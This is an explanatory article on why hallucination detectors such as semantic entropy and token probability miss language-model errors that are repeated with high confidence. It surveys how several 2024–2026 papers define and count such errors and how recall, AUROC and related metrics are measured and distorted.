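# How many confidently wrong answers each hallucination detector catches

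## Which errors remain when a model is consistent and sure of its answer?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It will answer almost any factual question fluently, but some of its answers are false, and these are usually called hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a method for spotting them without having the right answer to compare against. Many detectors measure whether a model gives different answers on different tries or spreads its probability over several candidates, because a model with no firm answer tends to do one or the other.

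Measuring a model's consistency and the probability of its answers works well enough to be useful, but it cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that the model repeats on every try with high probability. Researchers have begun to test detectors on these errors separately, mostly using short factual questions whose answers a grader can compare with a reference. In this literature, "confident" refers to these measurements, not to assertive wording or a state of mind.

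### One question, five answers

At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, after the temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them, so a model asked the same question five times may give different answers. Sampling agreement is the degree to which those answers are the same.

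Consider the question of what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. The right answer is hydrogen chloride. Here are two sets of five samples:

| Sample | Answers that vary | Answers that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas |
| 2 | It gives off hydrogen gas | It gives off hydrogen gas |
| 3 | Chlorine | Hydrogen |
| 4 | HCl gas | The gas is hydrogen |
| 5 | Hydrogen | Hydrogen gas |

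The samples are illustrative, but the error in the right-hand column is real. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the wrong answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

Semantic entropy turns each column into a number. In the form that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave it, the method samples several answers, sorts them into groups that mean the same thing, and computes how widely the samples spread over the groups. Two answers share a group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and another language model makes that call. In the simplest version p is the share of samples in a group, and

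H = −Σ p log p,

with the sum running over the groups. On the left there are three groups: two samples for hydrogen chloride, two for hydrogen, one for chlorine. With natural logarithms, H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.05, against a maximum of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 for five answers that all differ. On the right the wording changes a little and the meaning doesn't. There is one group, p = 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0.

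Zero is the lowest possible score, and five correct answers would also get it. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) bases its critique of the method on this case. When every sample falls into one group, the score is zero whether the group is right or wrong. The fuller version of the formula, which weights each sample by the probability the model gave it, doesn't help. It rescales the group probabilities to add up to one, so a lone group always gets a probability of one, however improbable its answers were.

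Drawing more samples helps only a little. If the model would produce the right answer in 2% of draws, ten samples miss it about four times in five, and a 95% chance of seeing it even once requires about 150 draws, which is unrealistic. OATML, the developers' research group at Oxford, published the blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to accompany the paper. It describes around five samples as plenty and puts the total computation at roughly ten times that of a plain answer.

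The grouping step can also wrongly put different answers together. For a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, the developers' system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system". Such errors hide real variation, so some answers that look repeated may differ.

### Token probability is a separate signal

Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if "hydrogen" gets 0.9 and "gas" after it gets 0.8, the answer gets 0.72. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms over the tokens instead, as *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does. Simhi and colleagues look only at the first token of the answer itself, because they saw that later tokens often have high probability whether the answer is right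 or wrong.

Token probability and sampling agreement are different measures, but they give nearly the same result for a one-word answer that can be phrased only one way. In that case, a token with a probability of 0.98 will turn up in almost every sample.

A model can repeat an answer at low probability. One of the questions in Simhi and colleagues' list asks who wrote the song "The Climb". Llama-3.1-8B answered Miley Cyrus, where the dataset credits a writer named Alexander. The first token had a probability of only 0.42, yet the semantic entropy over ten samples was zero to within rounding. If the other 0.58 had gone to other songwriters, ten samples in a row would have named Cyrus about once in six thousand tries. More likely, much of it went to other ways of opening the same answer, which semantic entropy pools and first-token probability doesn't. (The list has an even lower case, at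 0.31, but there the supposed error is "species richness" as the term for the number of species in an area. The dataset wants "biodiversity", and a biologist would probably side with the model.)

Conversely, a model can give a different answer in each sample, each with high probability. Models that write out their reasoning first are prone to this because token probabilities depend on all the preceding text. Once the reasoning in one sample has arrived at option C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, but the reasoning in another sample may lead just as firmly to B. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a measurement by Bahuguna on hard multiple-choice science questions. Samples that differed from the majority gave their answers by a median margin of 20.52 nats (units of natural logarithm), as firmly as the samples that agreed.

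*DECK* (2026) sorts errors into four cells along two axes, agreement and token-level confidence. Some researchers count an answer as confident when the samples agree, some when its token probability is high, and some only when both are true. Under any of these rules, the answers that qualify, right or wrong, form the confident stratum, and the wrong ones are confident errors. Tan and colleagues use agreement alone, and they call it a self-consistent error when every sample repeats the same wrong answer.

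### Varying errors and repeated errors

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to catch only confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Semantic entropy measures this kind of variation directly.

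"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" excludes falsehoods learned from training data, such as common misconceptions, false statements that earn a reward in training, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the paper, co-author Sebastian Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

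The omission matters more when more errors repeat. Farquhar and colleagues thought varying errors were the main category, partly because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect any kind of error. That is reasonable evidence about LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral, the models they mostly tested. It may not apply to later models, since Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became less common as models grew, while repeated errors held steady or rose slightly.

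The choice of questions matters too. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people commonly get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reported a mean semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, using five samples per question. Both are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1.61.

But a repeated error isn't always a falsehood the model learned. The model made the hydrochloric acid error after a friendly preamble in which a student asks for help with a school project. Simhi and colleagues had kept only questions that the model repeatedly answered correctly without the preamble. So the model could produce the right answer, yet it gave the wrong one with a first-token probability of 0.98 and an entropy of zero. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), makes this a separate axis, classifying errors by whether the model can produce the right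 answer under some other prompt. This matters for detection because rewording a question is more likely to expose an error when the model can produce the right answer.

The word "confabulation" has conflicting meanings in this literature. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for questions that a model gets wrong, without hedging, on every rewording, which is close to the reverse of Farquhar's sense. "Varying error" for Farquhar's sense and "repeated error" for the other are less ambiguous terms.

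### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each answer a risk score and flags the answer as probably wrong if the score is above a threshold. Recall is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers it flags. Suppose a set of confident answers contains 80 correct and 20 wrong ones. If a detector flags 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the correct ones, its recall on confident errors is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold can raise both figures but never reduce either. Recall therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector can reach 100% recall by flagging every answer.

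AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average. Most published figures are AUROCs, which are easy to misread. An AUROC of 0.8 does not mean that the detector catches 80% of the errors.

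Semantic entropy cannot separate right from wrong among answers whose samples all share one meaning. These answers all get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold flags either all of them or none. Agreement between samples does little better than chance when answers are instead selected by token probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.535 on one model and 0.516 on another.

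### Where else a detector can look

Semantic entropy and token probability are both uncertainty scores, based on the probabilities a model assigns to its output or the spread of the answers it samples. Other methods use different evidence.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Training a probe to predict whether an answer is correct requires answers already marked right or wrong. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy, so they needed no marked answers for training and no repeated sampling when in use. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would still miss every error the model repeats consistently across samples.

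Self-questioning means prompting the model that gave an answer to judge or re-examine it. In one common form, P(True), the prompt contains the question and the model's own answer, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "True". A relation test uses reworded, reversed or logically linked questions and checks whether the answers are consistent with one another. Second-model methods use a different model, in the hope that it does not make the same mistake. A second model that rates whether the answer is correct is called a judge model.

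Retrieval verification fetches documents from a search engine or a database and checks the answer against them. Kossen and colleagues point out that the method does not depend on how reliable the model's uncertainty is, though it can add considerable cost and delay.

There is some reason to expect each of these methods to catch errors that the uncertainty scores miss, but there are also reasons to doubt it. A probe uses the same activations that produced the error, and self-questioning relies on the same model. A second model has probably trained on much of the same text, and a search can return the same misconception that the model repeated. Only measurement can settle this, and it has to count how many of the errors missed by agreement and probability each method catches. Results on a mixed set of errors aren't enough, because a detector can do well there by catching the errors where the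 model's answers vary.

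## How is a wrong answer classed as confident, and how common are such errors?

Counting the confident errors a detector catches requires a rule for deciding which errors are confident. Three published rules all start from short factual questions with a reference answer, but they use different prompts, numbers of samples and score thresholds. An error that counts as confident under one rule may therefore not count under another.

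### Full agreement across sixteen answers

Tan and colleagues use Llama-3.1-70B to compare the model's greedy answer with the reference and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted, then drop the refusals. For every incorrect answer, they draw 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another, then compares the 16 answers in pairs, in both directions. They class the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers are equivalent.

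How strict this is depends on how often the model would give the answer on a single draw. If that probability is p, and the draws are independent, all k samples agree with probability p^k:

| Probability per draw | All 5 samples agree | All 10 agree | All 15 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 86% |

A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 per draw would pass a five-sample test more often than not, but would pass a fifteen-sample test only about one time in five. Chance largely determines whether such an error is included, so a second run of the same experiment would include a somewhat different set. An answer has an even chance of passing when its probability per draw is about 0.87 with five samples, or 0.955 with fifteen. A test with more samples admits fewer errors, but a larger share of them are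 ones the model repeats consistently.

Lowering the temperature, by contrast, makes the test more lenient. The probabilities in the table are those after temperature has been applied. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and a single rival has 0.2. Squaring gives 0.64 and 0.04, and rescaling raises the answer's probability to 0.94. It now passes the fifteen-sample test 40% of the time instead of 4%. With five samples at temperature 1, it would pass 33% of the time, so fifteen samples at 0.5 are slightly more lenient in this case. If many weak rivals share the remaining 0.2, squaring nearly eliminates them and the test becomes even more lenient. Simhi and colleagues saw the same effect in *HACK* when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 for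 the Mistral models, and semantic entropy classed more errors as certain.

The entailment model also makes mistakes. If it wrongly separates one sample in a hundred from the greedy answer, independently each time, then over fifteen comparisons 14% of the errors that do repeat would not be classed as confident. Long answers are probably affected more than one-word answers, since their wording can vary more. The opposite mistake, such as grouping "brain" with "central nervous system", classes some varying errors as confident.

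Tan and colleagues describe applying the agreement test only to wrong answers. The correct answers they compare with these errors need not be unanimous, so their test sets do not form a confident stratum in the strict sense, which requires right and wrong answers to meet the same condition.

### A fitted threshold, for questions the model can answer

*HACK* sorts errors along two axes, knowledge and certainty. Simhi and colleagues first test whether the model knows the answer to a question. They show it three solved examples and then the question, and collect six answers, one generated greedily and five at a temperature of 0.5. They conclude that the model has the knowledge if all six answers match the reference exactly, and that it lacks the knowledge if none do. They set aside the 3% to 5% of questions in between.

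The test covered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on two standard question sets. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the models got about two thirds right all six times and about 30% wrong all six times. On the real search queries in Natural Questions, they got about a third right every time and more than 60% wrong every time.

Simhi and colleagues then repeated the questions that a model could answer, this time with a different preamble. Some preambles were chatty requests for help, some imitated a persona and some demanded accuracy. Gemma had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" after an instruction to be "fully correct and factual". Llama had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal and switched to the Arctic fox after a similar instruction. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers went from right to wrong, depending on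 the model, question set and preamble.

Simhi and colleagues used steering to check that the knowledge axis separates two kinds of error. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to push them from a pattern typical of wrong answers towards one typical of right answers. It supplies no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others. This gap supports the distinction on average but not in every individual case, because steering failed on about four in five errors even where the model had given the right answer six times. Six wrong answers under one prompt also don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

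The certainty axis uses one of three scores: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, or semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1. For whichever score is in use, the researchers fit a threshold

T* = argmin over t of [number of wrong answers with certainty above t + number of right answers with certainty below t].

Suppose there are 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves 200 wrong ones above it and 250 right ones below it. The cost is 450, and T* is the threshold with the lowest cost. The wrong answers above it are the confident errors. (Semantic entropy runs in the other direction, so there a low value counts as certain.)

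Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers to set the threshold affects how many errors count as confident. Among questions that the model can answer, right answers naturally far outnumber wrong ones. With that mix, the best threshold is a low one that keeps the right answers above it, but more of the errors end up above it too. Simhi and colleagues confirmed this in early runs and chose equal numbers to avoid being accused of inflating the count.

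T* is a relative standard. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues report that T* for Mistral-7B's first-token probability was 0.5 with one preamble on TriviaQA. An answer whose first token has a probability of 0.55 therefore counts as "certain" in that setting, although few people would call a 55% chance certain.

*HACK* sorts wrong answers into four categories, based on whether the model can answer the question and whether it is confident in its answer. When the model can answer the question, a confident error is called "certainty misalignment" and an unconfident one "hesitation". When it lacks the answer, a confident error is an "uninformed guess" and an unconfident one is "informed hedging". The published counts of confident errors include only certainty misalignment.

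### Two axes and four cells

*DECK* splits answers by agreement and token-level confidence together, without the knowledge test. The answers come from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on about 500 questions from each of four question sets. The method measures agreement across five samples at temperature 1. Samples and token probabilities can each be turned into a score in several ways, so for each pairing of model and question set, it uses the agreement score and the confidence score with the highest AUROC.

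*DECK* sets the cut-off on each axis at the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. This is the same criterion as T*, because minimising the two kinds of mistake is the same as maximising J when there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The two rules still differ in which questions and scores they use, and in whether they apply a cut-off to one score or two.

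The two cut-offs create four cells, whose initials spell the name. The last column shows where the 205 wrong answers that Llama-3-8B gave to 500 TriviaQA questions fall, as worked out from the paper's counts of how many errors each score flagged:

| Cell | Agreement between samples | Token-level confidence | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Low | High | 23 |
| Entrenched | High | High | 35 |
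| Confabulation | Low | Low | 119 |
| Knotted | High | Low | 28 |

In Drift, the model gives different wrong answers on different tries, each with high confidence. In Confabulation, the familiar kind of hallucination, the answers also vary but confidence is low, so either agreement between answers or token-level confidence can flag the error. A Knotted error repeats with low confidence, so agreement misses it but token-level confidence can reveal it. An Entrenched error repeats with high confidence, so both scores miss it by definition. *DECK* predicts that, of the detectors it compares, only an independently trained judge model can catch Entrenched errors.

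On these figures, 17% of Llama's errors were Entrenched. The same counts imply that 202 of its 295 correct answers also had high agreement and high confidence. In total, 237 answers had both, and 35 of them, or 15%, were wrong.

The name of the second axis is a little misleading. In seven of the twelve pairings of model and question set, including this one, the best-scoring measure was P(True), which is based on the model's assessment of its own answer and need not match the probability of the answer's words. An answer with improbable wording can therefore fall in the Entrenched cell if the model then rates it almost certainly true (the cut-off here was 0.996).

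The share of answers in each cell also depends on the data used to fit the thresholds. When the thresholds were fitted on four fifths of the answers and used to sort the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn, a cell's share changed by up to 12.4 percentage points, though the largest cell usually stayed the largest.

### The same error under different rules

If a model repeats a common misconception in response to every prompt, Tan and colleagues class it as a self-consistent error, and *DECK* would probably put it in the Entrenched cell. *HACK* excludes it because the model fails the knowledge test. By contrast, Simhi and colleagues count the hydrochloric acid answer because the model gave it only after a friendly preamble. Tan and colleagues ask without one, so they would most likely have recorded a correct answer.

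For any one model, the errors that Tan and colleagues select should hardly overlap with those that *HACK* selects. A model that gives sixteen equivalent wrong answers to a question at a temperature of 0.5 will almost always fail a test that requires six correct answers at similar settings. Some overlap is possible because the two groups word their prompts differently and three solved examples may help the model find the answer. But most of Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors belong in the category that *HACK* calls uninformed guesses, which its prevalence figures exclude.

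Whether an answer counts as confident also depends on the score used. The answer "Miley Cyrus" to the question about "The Climb" would count as confident under semantic entropy but not under a first-token threshold of 0.5. An answer that varies from sample to sample but has a high probability each time would count as confident only under the threshold. Recall measured on one of these sets of errors therefore can't be used as recall on another, even when both papers describe the errors as confident or certain.

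### How many errors qualify

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found that 9% to 43% of errors made despite knowledge were confident, across six models, two question sets and three scores. These figures exclude errors on questions that the model never answered correctly, which made up about 30% of TriviaQA and more than 60% of Natural Questions. The paper left confident errors on those questions to future work.

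Some of the variation within the range comes from the choice of score:

| Share of errors despite knowledge that are confident | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, first-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% |
| Mistral-7B, semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, first-token probability | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 31.2% |

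On Natural Questions, the share for the base model doubles when first-token probability replaces semantic entropy. A high share can mean that the model is sure of many wrong answers. It can also mean that the score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, so any choice of T* leaves many answers on the wrong side. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation applies.

Confident errors make up a much smaller share of questions than of wrong answers. Of the questions it could answer, Mistral-7B got 4.9% wrong on TriviaQA and 9.2% wrong on Natural Questions when given the most natural preambles. Multiplying these rates by the first-token shares in the table gives confident error rates of about 1% and 4%. These figures are rough because Simhi and colleagues filtered out 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, mostly near-matches to the reference, before measuring confidence.

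Because T* varies by model, it can also hide a general rise in confidence. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, appears to cause such a rise. Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. By a fixed standard, the instruction-tuned model is much more often confidently wrong, but the two models' shares above T* on TriviaQA differ by only about five percentage points.

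Most of the evidence on model size comes from Tan and colleagues, who counted errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They tested nine models: five from the Qwen2.5 series, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series, with 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, the number of varying errors fell markedly while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 300 varying and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to a half although the number of self-consistent errors is the same.

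The trend doesn't show whether larger models keep the same misconceptions, because Tan and colleagues compared totals and did not follow individual questions from one model size to the next. A larger model may have lost some repeated errors while starting to repeat a single wrong answer on questions where a smaller model's wrong answers varied. This can happen even if the model's first choice stays the same. For example, a wrong answer is more likely to pass the fifteen-sample test if a larger model gives it a probability of 0.98 than if a smaller one gives it 0.85. An agreement score misses a repeated error whether it is new or also appeared in the smaller model. Tan and colleagues leave the cause of the trend open, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training.

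In a smaller comparison, Simhi and colleagues similarly found that the certainty of Gemma-2-27B's wrong answers was about the same as that of Gemma-2-9B's, or slightly higher. All of these models date from 2024, so applying the trend to the frontier systems of 2026 is an extrapolation.

*DECK* is from 2026, though the models it covers are older. It breaks down its cell shares by type of question, but the percentages cover all answers, right and wrong. The table gives them in the order Drift / Entrenched / Confabulation / Knotted:

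| Questions | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware, unanswerable | 27 / 62 / 8 / 3 | 0 / 72 / 0 / 28 | 0 / 71 / 0 / 29 |
| HaluEval | 10 / 36 / 32 / 22 | 12 / 65 / 14 / 10 | 12 / 49 / 9 / 29 |
| PopQA, popular subjects | 2 / 87 / 4 / 7 | 16 / 67 / 9 / 9 | 16 / 53 / 16 / 16 |
| PopQA, obscure subjects | 9 / 13 / 50 / 28 | 20 / 30 / 38 / 12 | 11 / 31 / 38 / 19 |

The 87% for Llama-3-8B on popular subjects is therefore not an error rate. Models tend to answer questions about well-known people and places correctly and consistently, and those correct answers belong in the Entrenched cell too. (There were also only 45 such questions.)

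At least 174 of GPT-4o's 351 errors on HaluEval, almost exactly half, were in the Entrenched cell. The model got 149 of 500 questions right, and even if all 149 correct answers were among the 323 in that cell, the other 174 were wrong. The same calculation puts the Entrenched share of errors at 24% or more for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 22% or more for Llama-3-8B. HaluEval is a benchmark that pairs right answers with made-up wrong ones, though here the models answered its questions themselves. The grading counts an answer as wrong unless it contains the one reference string, so some of these errors may be correct answers worded differently, and the true shares may be lower.

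On obscure subjects, Confabulation was the largest cell for all three models, as expected when a model has little relevant data. Yet about 30% of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash were Entrenched. *DECK* attributes this to PopQA's fixed question templates. When asked for the occupation of a person it has little data on, a model sometimes settles on a common answer such as "politician" and repeats it. The model can repeat this error without having a misconception about the person, because it has a strong default answer for that type of question.

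The SelfAware row is the least informative, though it looks the most alarming. These questions have no answer, and the grading counts a response as correct only if it contains a phrase such as "I don't know". For GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the agreement measure was exact word-for-word matching, which came out at zero for every question. All of their answers were therefore classed as high-agreement by default, whether or not the samples agreed. For Llama-3-8B, the agreement score varied, but it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.587, and the token score's AUROC was 0.502. Cut-offs fitted to such weak scores are a poor guide to how many of the errors were confident.

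## How is recall on confident errors measured, and what distorts the figure?

For a set C of confident errors,

recall = (number of errors in C with a risk score above t) / |C|.

To measure recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, a researcher ranks the correct answers by risk score, sets the threshold t just below the riskiest 5%, and counts the confident errors above it. With 800 correct answers, the detector wrongly flags 40. Fixing the false-alarm rate makes detectors comparable even when one outputs a probability and another an entropy.

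Tied scores limit which false-alarm rates a threshold can produce. If 90% of correct answers have a semantic entropy of zero, the false-alarm rate must be either 10% or less, or 100%.

### Which correct answers set the threshold

The 5% false-alarm rate can be measured over all correct answers or only the confident ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers, 800 of them confident, and a detector based on disagreement flags 50. Most of the flagged answers will be ones that vary, say 46, which leaves 4 confident ones. The false-alarm rate is then 5% among all correct answers but 0.5% among confident ones. Recall on confident errors will look poor at this threshold, partly because the threshold is so strict for confident answers.

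The larger pool suits a system that applies one threshold to all its outputs, while the smaller pool suits a system that first uses an uncertainty score to handle the varying answers and then checks the rest with a second detector. The smaller pool also better tests whether a detector can tell a confident error from a confident correct answer, because answers in the larger pool also differ in confidence.

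These differences can push an AUROC below 0.5. Tan and colleagues compare self-consistent errors with correct answers that need not be unanimous. If every such error had a semantic entropy of zero, it would tie with the correct answers at zero and rank as less risky than all the others. With a share v of correct answers at zero, the AUROC would be v/2. The 0.46 that they measured for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ would then mean that about 92% of the correct answers were at zero too. Against confident correct answers only, the same score would get exactly 0.5. (The real data are less tidy. They selected errors using fifteen samples and computed entropy from ten, and a few of their figures are slightly above 0.5.)

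### CM-Score

Simhi and colleagues proposed a metric in *HACK* for certainty misalignment, their term for confident errors on questions that the model can answer. The CM-Score is

|M ∩ C| / |C|,

where C is the set of these errors and M is the set of errors that a method successfully mitigates, for instance by making the model abstain.

Each of the three certainty scores produces its own set C. The strict version of the metric uses the intersection of these sets, which contains the errors that count as certain under all three scores. The loose version, CM-F, uses the union, which contains the errors that count as certain under at least one.

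Suppose three scores each pick out 50 errors, with 20 common to all three and 90 in the union. A method that mitigates 6 of the 20 common errors gets 30% on the strict version, and if it mitigates 45 of the 90 in the union, it gets 50% on the loose version. Adding a fourth score could shrink the intersection or enlarge the union, but never the reverse, so results based on different sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

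The CM-Score measures mitigation, so a method that abstains on every question gets a perfect 1. Simhi and colleagues therefore also report accuracy, overall and separately for answers that were initially wrong and initially right. For a method that only abstains, the CM-Score equals recall on confident errors, and the share of correct answers the method withholds is its false-alarm rate. The CM-Score can differ from recall when a method asks the model to reconsider, because the model may replace a wrong answer with a right one without flagging anything.

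The definition doesn't fix the false-alarm rate. If one method mitigates 40% of the confident errors and loses 5% of the correct answers, while another mitigates 60% and loses 25%, we can't tell from the two scores which is better. The second method may just have a lower threshold.

### What a pooled figure hides

Most evaluations put all errors together. Let w be the share of errors that are confident, and compare every error with the same pool of correct answers. A randomly drawn error is confident with probability w, so

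overall AUROC = w·A(confident) + (1 − w)·A(varying),

where each A is the AUROC for that kind of error and "varying" stands for all errors outside the confident stratum. Take the 0.46 from Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, and the 0.88 that Tan and colleagues measured there for varying errors. If a fifth of the errors are confident, the total is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.80. This looks like a respectable detector, though it does slightly worse than chance on every fifth error.

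A(confident) can't be calculated from the overall AUROC and w alone. With w = 0.2, an overall AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with any A(confident) from 0 to 1, depending on where A(varying) falls between 0.75 and 1. The weighting also affects how much each improvement raises the total. Raising A(confident) from 0.46 to 0.60 adds 0.028, while raising A(varying) from 0.88 to 0.92 adds 0.032, so a benchmark that reports only the total would rank the second change higher.

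A detector can even reach an AUROC of 0.80 when its score depends only on whether an answer is confident. Suppose that 20% of the errors and 80% of the correct answers are confident, and the detector gives every confident answer a risk of 0 and every other answer a risk of 1. Its AUROC is 0.40 on confident errors, 0.90 on other errors and 0.80 overall, but its recall on confident errors is zero unless it flags every answer.

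Pooling confident errors with varying ones is still standard practice. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with AUROC as the main metric. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and the benchmark leaves out the abstentions. The main results are split by task and by model but not by confidence. On the question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe called SAPLMA had an average AUROC of 0.81, against 0.63 for semantic entropy. These averages don't show whether the probe does better on confident errors, varying errors or both.

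### From AUROC to recall

Even an AUROC for confident errors alone isn't a recall figure. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that risk scores follow a normal distribution for correct answers and another for errors, with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and recall = Φ(d − z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate or 1.282 for 10%.

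| AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms | Recall at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 29% |
| 0.79 | 31% | 44% |
| 0.92 | 63% | 76% |

The last two rows are close to what Tan and colleagues measured for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored about 0.79 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on varying errors. Under this assumption, a fall from 0.92 to 0.79 halves recall at a 5% false alarm rate.

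The table is an illustration, and real scores can differ widely from it. For example, one detector might rank 60% of errors above every correct answer and scatter the other 40% at random among the correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and at 5% false alarms it catches 62% of errors. A second detector also has an AUROC of 0.80, but it ranks 60% of correct answers below every error and can't separate the other 40% from the errors. To keep false alarms at 5% of all correct answers, it can flag only an eighth of the answers in this mixed group, so it catches 12.5% of errors.

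Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS$_n$*, object to AUROC for a related reason. A user has to accept or reject each answer, and a metric that rates only the ranking of uncertainty scores doesn't show how good these decisions will be. Their alternative assigns a cost of 1 to accepting a wrong answer and a cost γ to rejecting any answer. A user who trusts the stated confidence q accepts the answer when 1 − q is at most γ. Since γ differs between users, the metric takes a weighted average of the costs over all its values. In the version they recommend when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, with n = 0, the cost of an answer from an open-ended system is

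1 − q if it is correct, and 1 − q − ln(1 − q) if it is wrong.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.19 at a confidence of 0.5 and 3.93 at 0.98. With n = 1, the penalties are 1.25 and 1.96. The metric therefore penalises confident errors without a cut-off to define them, and n determines the size of the penalty. But it averages over all answers, so the contribution of confident errors is again mixed with that of the other answers. It also requires a confidence score that can be interpreted as a probability, which entropy does not provide directly.

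### From recall to precision

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 confident answers are wrong and a detector has 50% recall at a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 50 errors and 90 correct answers, so only 36% of its flags are right. Of the 860 answers it lets through, 50 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5.8%.

In a test set with 500 wrong and 500 right answers, the same detector would flag 250 errors and 50 correct answers, so 83% of its flags would be right. Tan and colleagues use equal numbers to train probes on the same amount of data for each kind of error. The balance doesn't affect recall, the false-alarm rate or the expected AUROC, but precision calculated from such a set would be far higher than in ordinary use.

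### Wrong reference answers

A grader that relies on a wrong reference answer will mark a correct response as an error. If the model gives that response every time, the response counts as a confident error.

Suppose a model confidently gives 800 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. If the reference answers for 5% of the correct ones are faulty, the grader marks those 40 as wrong too, making 140 apparent errors. A detector that flags 60 of the real errors and 5% of correct answers would flag about 2 of the 40. Its measured recall would be 62 out of 140, or 44%, although its true recall is 60%. Even a perfect detector would have a measured recall of only 71%, because it would not flag the 40 correct answers that make up 29% of the apparent errors.

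Faulty references have little effect on measured recall outside the confident group, because fewer of the answers there are correct. Among 200 varying answers, 60 correct and 140 wrong, a 5% rate of faulty references would cause three correct answers to be marked wrong, and the detector's measured recall would be 59%. Label noise alone could therefore make confident errors look much harder to detect than varying ones.

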